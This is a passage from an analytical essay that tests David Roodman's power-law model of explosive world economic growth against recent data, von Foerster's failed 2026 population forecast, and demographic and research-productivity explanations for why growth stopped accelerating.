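Roodman only mildly prefers the series that starts in 10,000 BCE. His main reason is that language developed some 40,000 to 50,000 years ago and allowed ideas to spread much faster, so the same parameters may not apply before and after. The fits that start in 1 million BCE and use annual data after 1950 also give the economy of 1 million BCE a 98 percent chance of never exploding, which would mean that civilisation arose through extraordinary luck. Roodman allows that this may be true, since only a species that had been so lucky could ask the question. He also says that the model is surely incomplete, and that seems the more likely explanation for the 98 percent figure.

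He then tests how errors in the old data might affect the result. He first lowers every observation in proportion to its uncertainty, which cuts the figure for 10,000 BCE by almost two-thirds and the most recent ones by about 1 percent. The median explosion date moves from 2047 to 2050, and B falls to 0.492. He then raises the observations in the same way, which multiplies the oldest figure by 2.7. The median date is then 2043, and B is 0.616. The dates are therefore not sensitive to errors that all run in the same direction. The tests do not cover errors in different directions, such as a figure for 1 CE that is too high combined with one for 1000 CE that is too low.

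Estimating early incomes by a different method changes the explosion date more. Brad De Long's GWP series, which uses such a method, stops in 2000, so Roodman cuts his series off there for a fair comparison. The median explosion date is then 2031 with Roodman's series and 2022 with De Long's.

Roodman also applies the model to population and to income per person, again using data from 10,000 BCE onward, with every tenth year after 1950. The two columns of growth rates are calculated from his estimates and his data.

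| Series | B | Median explosion date | Standard error (years) | Model's growth rate at 2019 level | Actual average, 2010–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GWP | 0.552 | 2047 | 8 | 7.1% | 3.6% |
| World population | 0.558 | 2175 | 48 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| GWP per person | 1.699 | 2028 | 5 | 7.7% | 2.4% |
| Income per person in France | 0.945 | 2065 | 43 | 3.1% | 0.8% |

For population, the model's growth rate matches the actual one, and the explosion comes in 2175, more than 150 years away. When von Foerster and his colleagues fitted the power law to population in 1960, they put the explosion on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968 and has since fallen by about half. Roodman's different method and longer series explain part of the gap between the two dates, but he attributes the later date mainly to the worldwide fall in births. A power law can therefore fit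 centuries of data well and still give a date that a few decades of new data make untenable.

The two fits to income per person are weaker evidence. When the model is run forward from 10,000 BCE, the median history in both fits explodes before 6600 BCE, some 8,000 years before incomes took off. Roodman had expected the model to suit these series less well. A society can reinvest its total output in people, machines and ideas, but average income is the ratio of output to population, and one equation cannot model the two separately.

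### Where the 7 percent comes from

In the model, expected growth depends only on the size of GWP, which was $73,640 billion in 2019. Raising 73,640 to the power 0.552 gives about 486. Multiplying that by s, which is 0.000147, gives 0.071, or 7.1 percent a year. The constant loss δ is too small to change the result. Davidson also reports 7.1 percent as the median growth that the model predicts.

The smooth trend line gives a slightly lower rate. In his less technical account, Roodman draws a power law through the data with its explosion in 2047. The line reaches about $500 trillion ten years before that date and $30.7 quadrillion one year before it, so GWP rises about 61-fold while the remaining time falls to a tenth. GWP on such a line is proportional to the remaining time raised to the power −1/B, so 1/B is about 1.79. The growth rate is 1/B divided by the years remaining. In 2019, with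 28 years left, it was 1.79/28, or 6.4 percent.

In 2019 this line was rising by 6.4 percent a year, while actual GWP was growing by less than 4 percent. The fit still looks excellent right up to the present on a graph of GWP, because the line passes through roughly $79 trillion in 2019, close to the actual figure.

Shocks explain most of the gap between 6.4 and 7.1 percent. If GWP rises by 10 percent one year and falls by 10 percent the next, the average change is zero, but GWP ends up 1 percent lower than it began. So shocks that average zero in percentage terms keep the typical path below the one that average growth would suggest. In Roodman's equation for x, this effect and a smaller one from the curvature of the power law together add σ²B(B+1)/2 a year to x. This slows the fall of x as much as lowering s by σ²(B+1)/2 would. With his estimates, s effectively drops from 0.000147 to 0.000131,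 about 11 percent.

Reducing 7.1 percent by 11 percent gives 6.4 percent, the same as the trend line. Starting from 6.4 percent growth in 2019, the explosion is 1/(0.552 × 0.064), or about 28, years away, which matches the median date of 2047. The typical explosion date therefore follows from the 6.4 percent rate, while 7.1 percent is the average growth rate at the 2019 level of GWP.

This does not fully account for Davidson's number, because he describes it as a median. The same arithmetic gives median growth of about 6.8 percent over the twelve months after 2019. Rounding or small differences between his fit and Roodman's could explain the remaining 0.3 points. The choice among these figures matters little for the comparison with actual growth of about 3.5 percent.

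### Why predicted growth is higher than actual growth

Davidson gives two reasons for the gap. GWP is larger than it has ever been, and the model treats past shortfalls in growth as bad luck that has no bearing on the future.

Comparing the model's growth rate with actual growth in each decade clearly shows the effect of size. The middle column gives the model's rate, sY^B, calculated from GWP at the start of each period and Roodman's preferred estimates. The model's average over a whole decade would be a little higher, because the rate rises as GWP grows.

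| Period | Model's growth rate at the start | Actual average growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–1960 | 1.7% | 4.7% |
| 1960–1970 | 2.2% | 5.0% |
| 1970–1980 | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| 1980–1990 | 3.5% | 3.1% |
| 1990–2000 | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| 2000–2010 | 4.9% | 3.9% |
| 2010–2019 | 6.0% | 3.6% |

The model predicts faster growth for a larger economy. GWP was almost 14 times as large in 2019 as in 1950, so the model's growth rate more than quadrupled, but actual growth fell. The model greatly underestimated growth in the 1950s and 1960s and has overestimated it since the 1980s. Fast growth after the war contributed to the later overestimates by making the economy much larger.

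Each shock in the model is independent of those before it, so a decade of slow growth does not make another slow decade more likely. Suppose two worlds both have a GWP of $74 trillion, but one has grown at 1 percent a year for 20 years and the other at 10 percent. The model forecasts growth of about 7 percent for both, because it uses only present GWP. An economist would normally treat those 20 years as evidence about future growth.

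A shortfall still has a lasting effect on the level of GWP, because nothing in the model pulls GWP back up to its old trend. It also delays the explosion. But however long growth has stayed at 3.5 percent, the model forecasts that it will return next year to the rate implied by the size of the economy.

This assumption would be reasonable if shortfalls came from separate events, such as an epidemic followed much later by a war. It is less reasonable if they have a persistent cause, such as falling birth rates. The two cases are hard to tell apart from a single year's growth because the shocks in the fitted model are large. Their standard deviation is 10 percentage points, so one year of 3.5 percent growth when the model predicts 7 is ordinary, though a long run of such years is harder to attribute to chance.

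### How slowly the explosion date moves

Because the forecast ignores past growth, disappointing growth delays the explosion only slowly as long as the parameters stay fixed. The size of the delay follows from the basic equation. Let p be predicted growth and a actual growth. The remaining wait is 1/(Bp) years. Since p is proportional to Y^B, it rises by a fraction Ba each year, and the wait shrinks by the same fraction. Multiplying the two gives Ba × 1/(Bp), or a/p. The wait therefore shortens by a/p years during each calendar year, and the explosion date moves later by

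1 − a/p years per year

The predicted explosion date stays the same if actual growth equals predicted growth, and moves a full year later each year if growth is zero. With actual growth at 3.5 percent and predicted growth at 7 percent, it moves half a year later each year. Using the trend line's 6.4 percent for predicted growth makes that 0.45 years.

Suppose GWP grows at exactly 3.5 percent a year from 2019 onward and nobody re-estimates the model. By 2029, the median explosion date would move only from 2047 to about 2052, while predicted growth would rise from 7.1 to 8.6 percent because the economy would be larger. In 2047, the model would predict 12 percent growth for the following year and an explosion in about 2063, still 16 years away. Steady growth at 3.5 percent would thus widen the gap between predicted and actual growth.

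The explosion date responds faster to new data when the model's parameters are re-estimated. The median date is 2031 when Roodman's series stops in 2000 and 2047 when it runs to 2019, so 19 more years of data delayed it by 16 years. If he had kept the parameters from the shorter series and updated only the level of GWP, the date would have moved to about 2040. Roughly half of the delay therefore came from the lower level of GWP that slow growth produced, and the other half from the new estimates, in which B fell from 0.595 to 0.552.

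## Does growth of about 3.5 percent refute the models?

World growth has averaged between 3 and 4 percent a year in every decade since 1970. Over the same period, the growth rate on Roodman's trend line has risen from 2.3 to 8.5 percent. This gap doesn't refute the fitted model, because its random shocks are so large that long stretches of below-trend growth are compatible with it. Stronger evidence against the models comes from the richest countries and from the failure of a similar forecast for population.

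### Growth since 1950

The table compares actual growth in each period with the trend line's growth rate at the period's midpoint. The trend line's rate is 1.79 divided by the number of years left until 2047. Actual growth comes from Roodman's series up to 2019 and from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) for 2025 and 2026. The latest IMF figures appear in Associated Press' *IMF Raises its Forecast for World Growth this Year* (2026).

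| Period | Actual growth per year | Growth on the trend line |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–1960 | 4.7% | 1.9% |
| 1960–1970 | 5.0% | 2.2% |
| 1970–1980 | 3.8% | 2.5% |
| 1980–1990 | 3.1% | 2.9% |
| 1990–2000 | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| 2000–2010 | 3.9% | 4.3% |
| 2010–2019 | 3.6% | 5.5% |
| 2025 | 3.5% | 8.1% |
| 2026 | 3.1% (forecast) | 8.5% |

In the 1960s, actual growth was more than twice the rate implied by the trend line. The two were almost equal in the 1980s, and actual growth has been lower since about 1990. The world economy is now growing at roughly 3.5 percent, a rate the trend line passed in about 1996.

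The forecast for 2026 reflects an unusual year. Heavy investment in AI infrastructure is offsetting an energy shock from the war in the Middle East, according to Business Standard's *AI investment props up global growth, but war, debt threaten outlook* (2026). Petya Koeva Brooks, the IMF's deputy research director, said growth would have fallen to 2.5 percent if countries and companies had not drawn down oil reserves and switched suppliers. In Roodman's model, a war is a random shock, so one poor year is weak evidence against the model. But growth in 2025 was also less than half the line's rate, and the IMF expects only 3.4 percent in 2027.

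Slower growth has left output far below the trend line, which gives a GWP of about $132 trillion for 2026, in the 1990 dollars of Roodman's series. Even if GWP had grown by 3.5 percent every year since 2019, it would be about $94 trillion, and the pandemic has probably made it smaller.

Roodman and the IMF both weight countries by purchasing power. Market exchange rates give poorer countries less weight because their prices are lower. Those countries have recently grown faster, so world growth is lower by this measure, and the gap between the model and actual growth is somewhat wider. For 2026, the IMF forecasts growth of 2.1 percent in advanced economies and 3.7 percent in all others. Its world figure of 3.1 percent implies a weight of about 60 percent for the others. At market exchange rates their weight is nearer 40 percent, which would put world growth at roughly 2.7 percent in 2026 and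 3.0 percent in 2025.

### Roodman's percentile test

Roodman checked how well his model would have predicted each observation from the earlier ones. For 1820, he fitted the model to the data up to 1700 and simulated many paths from 1700 to 1820. Actual GWP in 1820, $741 billion, was higher than in 95 percent of the simulations, which puts it at the 95th percentile. He did this for 14 dates from 1600 to 2019. If the model is right, the 14 percentiles should spread roughly evenly between 0 and 100, and a low one should not make the next more likely to be low.

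GWP in 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2019 fell between the 20th and 30th percentiles. Each result is unremarkable by itself, since three outcomes in ten should fall below the 30th percentile.

Growth at half the predicted rate can give such a mild result because nine years is a short time and the modelled shocks are large. Over nine years, growth of 7 percent multiplies GWP by 1.84 and growth of 3.5 percent multiplies it by 1.36, so the slower economy ends up about 26 percent smaller. The fitted standard deviation is about 10 percentage points for one year's growth and about 30 points over nine years, so a shortfall of 26 percent is well within the ordinary range.

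The shortfall between 2010 and 2019 was smaller still, because the predicted rate in 2010 was nearer 6 percent. A rough calculation with Roodman's preferred estimates puts GWP in 2019 at about the 23rd percentile of the paths that start in 2010, which agrees with his result. But the test is weak. By the same calculation, GWP would have fallen below the 5th percentile only if it had grown by less than about 0.7 percent a year for nine years. Growth has not been that slow over any such period since 1950, so the test could hardly have rejected the model in any decade since then.

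The test has low power because the model's shocks are too large. Roodman concludes that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts. If the standard deviation were 2 points a year, which is still generous for growth since 1950, the shortfall between 2010 and 2019 would be about four standard deviations, far too large to be chance. This probably overstates the case, because an economy that varies little from year to year can still have slow swings that last for decades. But the percentiles are mild at least as much because the model exaggerates the noise as because it predicts accurately.

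### Four low results in a row

The four consecutive low results are more informative together than any one of them alone. If the observations are independent, the chance that four particular ones all fall below the 30th percentile is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8 percent. By the usual standards, that would be good evidence against the model.

But nobody picked those four dates in advance. A run of four low values anywhere in the series would have drawn the same attention, and the chance of such a run among 14 independent observations is about 6 percent. If four values in a row above the 70th percentile would have seemed just as damaging, the chance of a run of either kind is about 13 percent. The 30 percent cut-off is also a choice made after seeing the results. So the run suggests that the model is wrong, but it would not persuade anyone who had good reasons to believe the model.

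By the same test, the industrial revolution is harder to reconcile with the model than the recent slowdown is. GWP in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the model's predictions, even though each new fit included the fast growth before it. Under the model, the chance of three such values in a row is 0.1 percent for dates picked in advance and about 1 percent for a run anywhere among 14 dates.

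Roodman fitted his preferred model to data through 2019, so growth since then can further test its forecasts. If GWP grew by an average of 3 to 3.5 percent a year over the seven years to 2026, it is now between about the 15th and 18th percentiles of the model's paths from 2019. This rough calculation ignores errors in the estimates. Five low values in a row have a 0.2 percent chance of occurring at dates picked in advance, and about a 2 percent chance of occurring somewhere among 15 dates.

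All these figures assume that the observations are independent. If slow growth in one period tends to be followed by slow growth in the next (serial correlation), a run of low values is less surprising. Suppose that a low value raises the chance of another low one from 30 to 60 percent, while low values remain as common overall as before. The chance of four in a row then rises from 0.8 to 6.5 percent for dates picked in advance, and from about 6 to 31 percent for a run somewhere among 14 observations. In the extreme case where one low value guarantees the next three, the chance of all four is 30 percent, the same as for a single low value.

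Serial correlation is quite likely, given the runs of high values in the nineteenth century and low ones since 1990. It would make the recent run weaker evidence against long-run acceleration in growth. But Roodman's model assumes no serial correlation, and if serial correlation explains the low values, it is also a reason to expect slow growth next year. That weakens the forecast for the next few decades, even if the long-run trend holds.

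### Growth at the frontier

GWP growth is a lenient test of the models because it includes catch-up growth in China and other poorer countries. Growth in output per person in the leading countries is a more direct test of whether people find new ideas faster in a larger, richer economy.

Output per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870, making it about 19 times as large by 2019. If the growth rate had risen with income at the exponent Roodman found for GWP, 0.552, it would have gone from 2 percent to about 10 percent. At the exponent he found for French income per person, 0.945, it would have passed 30 percent. The growth rate did not rise, and Davidson thinks that recent data suggest, if anything, a slowdown.

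Roodman's fit to French income per person implies almost four times the actual growth of the 2010s, a wider gap than for his fit to GWP, which implies about twice the actual growth. The French fit is a poor model in other ways, so its exact numbers deserve little weight. The American comparison depends less on any particular fit, because it requires only that incomes rose many times over while their growth rate stayed the same.

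Davidson reports that GWP growth has fallen short of the predictions of long-run explosive models since 1960, and frontier growth has fallen short since 1900. A 120-year shortfall in well-measured data is much harder to attribute to bad luck than three decades of results near the 25th percentile. Frontier growth has also been steady, so large random shocks are not a plausible explanation.

The American comparison, which uses output per person, is not quite a fair test of Roodman's main fit, which describes total output. A country's total output can accelerate while its output per person does not, if its population growth speeds up. But growth in total output is not rising in rich countries either. The IMF expects the American economy to grow by 2.3 percent in both 2026 and 2027, and advanced economies overall to grow by about 2 percent.

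One reply is that the frontier may advance in spurts. French income per person barely grew for 18 centuries before modern growth began, and anyone who extrapolated from those years would have missed the change. Davidson argues that the steady growth since 1900 might be a temporary break in a longer acceleration, and that 120 years is too little evidence to rule out faster growth later. Roodman says it is hard to tell a permanent slowdown from "merely a century-scale pause".

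Two centuries of modern growth are a small part of the record, and the reply is a good reason not to treat 2 percent as a law of nature. But accepting it means abandoning the smooth relationship between size and growth that Roodman's dates depend on. If growth jumps at irregular intervals, the next jump might come in 2040 or in 2400, and we can't use a power law fitted to the past to predict which. Explosive growth would still be possible, but the model would no longer support the prediction that it is a few decades away.

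### Comparison with earlier slowdowns

Roodman points out that earlier slowdowns in growth ended with bursts of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment. The longest slowdown in his series runs roughly from 200 BCE to 1000 CE. If growth could lag for 1,200 years and then accelerate, half a century of slow growth might seem trivial.

In the model, growth rises with GWP, so a period without acceleration is a severe test only if GWP increases a great deal during it, however many years it lasts. GWP rose about 1.7-fold between 200 BCE and 1000 CE. With B at 0.552, that should have raised the growth rate by about a third. Plagues, wars and errors in the data could easily hide an increase that small.

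From 1970 to 2019, GWP rose 5.4-fold, or almost two and a half doublings. Under the model, the growth rate should have become about two and a half times as high. Instead it fell from an average of 5 percent in the 1960s to 3.6 percent in the 2010s. The data for this period are the best in the series. By the model's logic, these 49 years are a much harder test than the 1,200 years of the ancient slowdown.

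The present slowdown may still end, but recoveries from earlier slowdowns are weak evidence that it will, because the economy had never before grown so much without its growth speeding up in the period that Roodman's series covers in detail.

### The population forecast for 13 November 2026

The power law had already failed once as a forecast. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted it to world population in *Doomsday* and calculated that population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. They used 24 population estimates covering about 2,000 years (IBTimes UK, *'Another Doomsday?'*, 2026). The feedback exponent was close to 1, according to an abstract for a 2010 meeting of the Canadian Mathematical Society. With an exponent of exactly 1, population doubles whenever the time remaining halves, and its growth rate is 1 divided by the number of years left.

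The choice of day was a joke. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, told Gibbs (2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*) that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the calculated date had an error margin of five and a half years either way. Rocha (2026, *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*), who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, says that von Foerster did not believe the forecast. According to Rocha, von Foerster expected social, biological or ecological limits to restrain population, and wanted to show that past data are a poor guide to a system that can regulate itself.

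The date has now passed, and there are a little over 8 billion people. The forecast has failed even allowing for its error margin, which extends to the middle of 2032. For an explosion in 2032, population would already have to be growing by about 18 percent a year, and it is growing by about 1 percent.

The forecast did well for decades despite its absurd conclusion. In 1987, Stuart Umpleby published an article called *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation gave relatively accurate projections until about 1993, almost exactly halfway from 1960 to the predicted date. According to the Canadian Mathematical Society abstract, population was ahead of schedule in 1994, but the data up to 2010 no longer supported the model.

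Population growth fell below the predicted rate well before population fell below the predicted level. In Roodman's data, growth peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968, when the equation implied only 1.7 percent. The equation's rate reached 2.1 percent in 1979 and kept rising, so actual growth must have been lower from then on. Because population had grown faster than predicted before then, it stayed above the predicted level for about 14 more years. Similarly, GWP growth fell below Roodman's trend line around 1990, after decades above it, and GWP itself is now far below the line.

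In the 1950s and early 1960s, the relationship between population and its growth rate disappeared and then reversed. Bradshaw, Judge and colleagues compared the two using annual estimates from 1800 to 2023 in *Earth has surpassed its sustainable human carrying capacity* (*Environmental Research Letters*, 2026). From 1800 to 1949, the growth rate tended to be higher when population was larger, as von Foerster's equation requires. There was no clear relationship in the 1950s. Since 1962, the growth rate has fallen almost linearly as population has risen, and population size accounts for 95 percent of the variation in the rate. The change came later in poorer regions and reached sub-Saharan Africa only in about 2010.

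Bradshaw and colleagues extend this straight line to zero growth, where population would stop rising at between 11.7 and 12.4 billion, sometime between 2067 and 2076. They acknowledge that the projection assumes the line will keep its present form. The same kind of assumption failed in 1960, so the good fit since 1962 does not make the projection reliable.

Bradshaw and colleagues interpret the reversal as a sign that humanity has exceeded what the earth can sustain. The ecologist Phillip Haubrock objects that it is consistent with the demographic transition, in which people choose to have fewer children. In their *Reply to comment on 'Global human population has surpassed Earth's sustainable carrying capacity'* (2026), Bradshaw and colleagues answer that the transition describes what happened but doesn't by itself explain it. Both sides accept that growth has fallen while population has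 risen, so the 1960 forecast failed whichever side is right.

The population forecast is an imperfect precedent for GWP. Roodman notes that output growth has slowed less than population growth because incomes have kept rising. The two cases are also not independent, since slower population growth directly reduces GWP growth. Even so, the precedent undermines the argument that a power law deserves trust as a forecast because it fits thousands of years of data. Von Foerster's equation fitted about 2,000 years of data and stayed close to actual population for another three decades before failing.

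### What the slowdown counts against

Read literally, Roodman's fitted model forecasts that growth will keep rising with the size of the economy, as strongly as it is estimated to have done in the past, and will pass 30 percent in about 2040. The evidence counts heavily against this. The percentile test would not be enough by itself, but frontier growth has not accelerated for more than a century, and GWP has risen more than fivefold since 1970 while its growth rate fell. Explosive growth by 2040 remains possible, but something would have to change first, which the fitted model does not require.

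The models also attribute growth before 1900 to feedback between population and ideas. Slow growth today is little evidence for or against that explanation. Davidson argues that recent data are not evidence against the models themselves, because the models assume that extra output leads to extra people, which has not been true in developed countries since about 1880. He thinks the data confirm that the models work only where that assumption holds.

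Restricting a theory to the period it already fits is somewhat risky, but Davidson's restriction has separate support from birth rates, which fell at about the right time and can be measured independently of GWP. Kremer's fuller 1993 model also included a fall in fertility at high incomes, so the restriction predates its use in this defence. The defence is therefore reasonable, but it does not confirm the models, because other explanations of the slowdown would predict the same growth rates.

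Evidence from before 1900 bears more directly on the explanation, but it is mixed. Kremer's comparison of isolated regions supports the explanation. The three high percentiles in Roodman's test suggest that something besides the size of the economy changed in the nineteenth century. Yakovenko, a physicist, refitted population data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that no single curve covers the whole period. In his analysis, population at first grew exponentially, at about 0.03 percent a year, then gradually faster, and entered a power-law phase only around 1700, a change he attributes to the industrial revolution and fossil fuels. Extrapolating that phase gives an explosion in 2030, close to von Foerster's date, so a curve can fit a long acceleration well and still be useless as a forecast once the acceleration has ended.

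Davidson is mainly interested in a conditional claim. If machines could do the work of people and higher output could pay for more machines, labour would become accumulable again, and growth would once more rise with the size of the economy. The data since 1950 do not test this claim, because its condition has not been met. The present investment in AI infrastructure does not test it either, because any investment boom can raise growth for a few years, whether or not the machines eventually replace workers. People who accept the claim and people who reject it would both expect ordinary growth while the economy still depends on human labour, so growth of 3.5 percent gives neither group a reason to change its mind.

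## Why growth stopped accelerating

Long-run explosive models put present growth at about 7 percent a year, but observed growth is about 3.5 percent. A forecaster who attributes the shortfall to bad luck can start from the model's rate, while one who thinks something lasting has changed has reason to start from the observed rate, which is called anchoring. Anchoring delays explosive growth by decades. The growth multiplier model, Davidson's anchored variant of Roodman's model, starts from the growth rate now observed and raises it as GWP increases. Its median first year of growth above 30 percent is 2082, compared with 2043 when Davidson uses Roodman's original model.

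Growth in an anchored model can still accelerate from today's rate, so it also matters why the acceleration stopped. People in rich countries may no longer respond to higher output by having more children. New ideas may have become too hard to find. Growth may have moved from one fairly steady rate to another all along, rather than accelerating smoothly. Or the acceleration may only have paused. More than one of these could be true.

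### Higher output stopped leading to more people

Long-run explosive models assume that higher output leads to more people. That link broke in the richer countries around 1880, when fertility fell in Britain, France, the Netherlands and the United States even as incomes kept rising. Other countries followed later, and according to Roodman, the world average fell from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. Extra output then made people richer and better educated rather than increasing the population.

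The timing is consistent with falling births having ended the acceleration. In output data for the United States, England and France, Davidson found clear acceleration in series that start in 1700 or 1800, but very little in series that start in about 1900, about twenty years after births began to fall. Worldwide, population growth and GWP growth both peaked in the 1960s. The world figures are weaker evidence, because slower population growth reduces GWP growth arithmetically even if it has no effect on ideas. That objection does not apply to output per person at the frontier.

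Charles Jones's model in the 2001 version of *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* produces both the acceleration and its end. In the model, people start close to subsistence. A new idea raises income per person, families have more surviving children, and the larger population finds more ideas. Around the industrial revolution, a rising share of people working on new ideas speeds growth up further. Once people are rich enough, fertility falls, population stops responding to output, and growth no longer accelerates.

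Oded Galor and David Weil's *Population, Technology, and Growth* (2000) makes fertility depend on how fast technology improves. While technology improves slowly, a larger population speeds up the improvement, and growth rises. Rapid technical change makes education more valuable, so parents have fewer children and spend more on educating each one. Lower fertility then slows growth, which raises fertility again.

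Both models fit the broad history, but the economists who built them knew that history and added a fall in fertility to match it. Davidson finds the models persuasive as explanations, though he warns against trusting such complicated models too far. They also differ in how growth behaves after births have fallen. Galor and Weil's model then behaves roughly like Paul Romer's 1990 model, in which a constant number of researchers keeps technology growing at a constant rate. Jones's behaves like a semi-endogenous growth model, in which ideas get harder to find and steady growth needs a growing number of researchers.

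### Why semi-endogenous models predict a slowdown

Semi-endogenous models use the same equation for ideas as Kremer's model, but with the number of researchers, X, in place of total population:

dA/dt = c·X^λ·A^φ

Technology, A, grows at a constant rate only if the growing number of researchers exactly offsets the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. For φ below 1, that gives

growth of technology = λ × growth of researchers / (1 − φ)

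Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors estimated φ at −2.1 for the United States in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). With λ at 1, technology grows a little less than a third as fast as the number of researchers. Income per person grows faster than technology because higher output also pays for more machines. If capital has an exponent of 0.3 in the production function, income growth of 2 percent a year requires technology to grow by 1.4 percent and the number of researchers by about 4.3 percent.

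Roodman points out that population growth in the United States fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, yet income per person kept growing at much the same rate. If population growth drives income growth, income growth should have slowed.

The usual explanation is that the number of researchers grew much faster than the population, as rich countries devoted a rising share of their resources to research and countries such as Japan joined the frontier. According to Davidson, the number of researchers has grown exponentially for about 80 years while income growth has stayed constant. This explanation implies slower growth in future, because the share of people doing research cannot rise for ever, and eventually the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population. Even in the United Nations' high projection, population growth slows to 0.7 percent a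 year by 2100. With φ at −2.1, that would eventually support income growth of only about 0.3 percent a year.

If the number of researchers stopped growing today, technology growth would slow gradually, from 1.4 percent a year to 0.7 percent in about 23 years and about 0.3 percent after 80 years.

Davidson thinks there is about a 75 percent chance that population growth is the ultimate cause of the recent steady economic growth. He therefore thinks that economic growth is more likely to slow this century than to stay constant, unless AI changes this. He sees about a 20 percent chance that some mechanism would keep growth exponential until 2100.

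One candidate explanation is a model Pietro Peretto published in 2020. In it, research has increasing returns, which would normally make growth accelerate, but new firms keep entering the market and spread the research more thinly. This keeps growth constant without relying on population. Davidson doubts the model because it implies that firms multiply faster than people, while many real markets have become more concentrated. The model also implies that output would become infinite if a government banned new firms.

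If falling births ended the acceleration and semi-endogenous models describe what followed, a forecast anchored at 3.5 percent is too high for the long run. Growth would accelerate again only if something other than births, such as AI, allowed rising output to expand the supply of labour again.

### Did diminishing returns to research end the acceleration?

Growth might have stopped accelerating even if people had kept having large families. With φ at −2.1, each doubling of technology cuts the absolute improvement from a given research effort by about 77 percent. A decline that steep might by itself have outweighed the benefit of a larger population.

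Davidson considered this and concluded that it probably did not. Kremer's condition shows why. Growth rises with the size of the economy if

α + λ/(1 − φ) > 1

In Kremer's model, α is the exponent on population, the only accumulable input apart from technology. In models with more inputs, α is the sum of the exponents on all inputs, other than technology, that grow when output grows. The second term is technology's contribution. When λ is 1 and φ is −2.1, that term is 1/3.1, or about 0.32, so α has to exceed 0.68.

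| Estimate of φ | Data | α needed for growth to rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | GWP since 10,000 BCE | any positive value |
| 0.07 | GWP since 1 million BCE | any positive value |
| −2.1 | United States since 1930, Bloom and co-authors | 0.68 |
| −3.0 | United States since 1930, Roodman's recalculation | 0.75 |

The two American estimates differ because Bloom and his co-authors divide research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers, to measure effort by the number of people, while Roodman divides it by consumer prices. Roodman's measure of effort grows faster, so research productivity appears to fall faster.

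Before births fell, people, capital and skills could all accumulate. Roodman's illustrative exponents for them add up to an α of 0.9, well above the threshold for accelerating growth. Kremer's value of 2/3 is just below it, but he thought that figure allowed generously for land. If land and other natural resources account for between a tenth and a quarter of production, growth would have kept rising despite the diminishing returns that Bloom and his co-authors found. Once people no longer accumulate, α falls to 0.3 if only capital remains, or 0.6 if skills do too, and both values are below the threshold. On these numbers, growth stopped accelerating because births fell, and diminishing returns alone would not have been enough to stop it.

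That argument shows that growth would have kept rising, but not how fast. Under Roodman's formula linking φ to the feedback exponent B, a φ of −3.0 implies a B of about 0.15, compared with 0.55 in his preferred fit. At 0.15, the rise in GWP from 1970 to 2019 should have raised the growth rate by less than a third, instead of multiplying it by about two and a half. War, oil shocks or the end of post-war reconstruction could have hidden an increase that small. It would be harder to miss at the frontier, in the United States, where output per person grew about 14-fold between 1870 and 2016. At the same exponent, that would have raised growth from 2 percent to about 3 percent. So diminishing returns may explain much of the gap between predicted and actual world growth, but they do not fully explain why US growth has been so steady.

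Davidson also makes the reverse claim, that falling births would have ended the acceleration even if diminishing returns had been much milder. If research needs people, he is right for any φ below 1, because a population that has stopped growing cannot keep raising the growth rate of technology. But if money can buy research directly, as Roodman assumes, a richer society can keep buying more of it. With capital as the only other input that can accumulate, growth would then stop rising only if φ was below about −0.4. Both of Roodman's long-run estimates of φ are well above that. Under Roodman's assumption, growth should have kept accelerating after births fell if φ had stayed near 0.2, so the demographic explanation also needs diminishing returns.

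The estimates of φ are therefore central, but they conflict. Roodman's preferred long-run figure has a standard error of 0.18, so sampling error can't explain a gap of more than 3 between the estimates. Returns to research may have worsened in the twentieth century, or one-off changes such as better institutions may have inflated the long-run figure. Roodman accepts that ideas may have become harder to find in the last 50 years, but sees no clear trend over the longer record.

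More recent work supports a negative value for modern economies without measuring φ directly. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2022) found that total factor productivity, a standard measure of technology, rises by roughly constant amounts instead of constant percentages. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) tested the idea with Bayesian methods and reached the same conclusion across countries and periods, even when they started by giving the additive model a low probability. If productivity rose by the same amount each year while the number of researchers grew, φ must be below zero. Constant additions also mean that percentage growth halves each time productivity doubles, so the additive model predicts a continuing slowdown.

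An average for the whole economy can hide large differences between industries. Bloom and his co-authors put φ at 0.8 for computer hardware. If such industries made up more of the economy, returns to research might fall less steeply. If they don't, and diminishing returns are the main cause of the slowdown, restoring the link between output and labour would speed growth up only slowly. With B at 0.15 and growth at 3.5 percent, the explosion date would be about 190 years away.

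### One slow step instead of a smooth acceleration

Ben Garfinkel proposes that the growth rate rose once, slowly, between about 1500 and 1900, rather than accelerating smoothly throughout history. In his account, it stopped rising because that transition was complete. He also argues that new ideas were not the main source of growth before the industrial revolution.

Most research on very long-run growth emphasises a structural change. Davidson gives a model by Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott as an example. At first people produce mainly with land, which is scarce, so each extra worker adds less than the last. Meanwhile, technology improves until firms can profit from methods that use much less land. Once they switch, land scarcity no longer holds growth back. The switch happens only once, though it can take a long time.

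The nineteenth century is the best evidence for this view. In Roodman's percentile test, GWP was surprisingly high in 1820, 1870 and 1913. The growth rates below show how large the break was. The middle column gives the model's rate at the start of each period, calculated from his preferred estimates. Those estimates use the whole record, including the industrial revolution, so the comparison favours the model.

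| Period | Model's growth rate at the start | Actual average growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1500–1600 | 0.33% | 0.25% |
| 1600–1700 | 0.37% | 0.13% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.40% | 0.52% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.56% | 0.84% |
| 1870–1913 | 0.71% | 2.1% |
| 1913–1940 | 1.2% | 2.2% |

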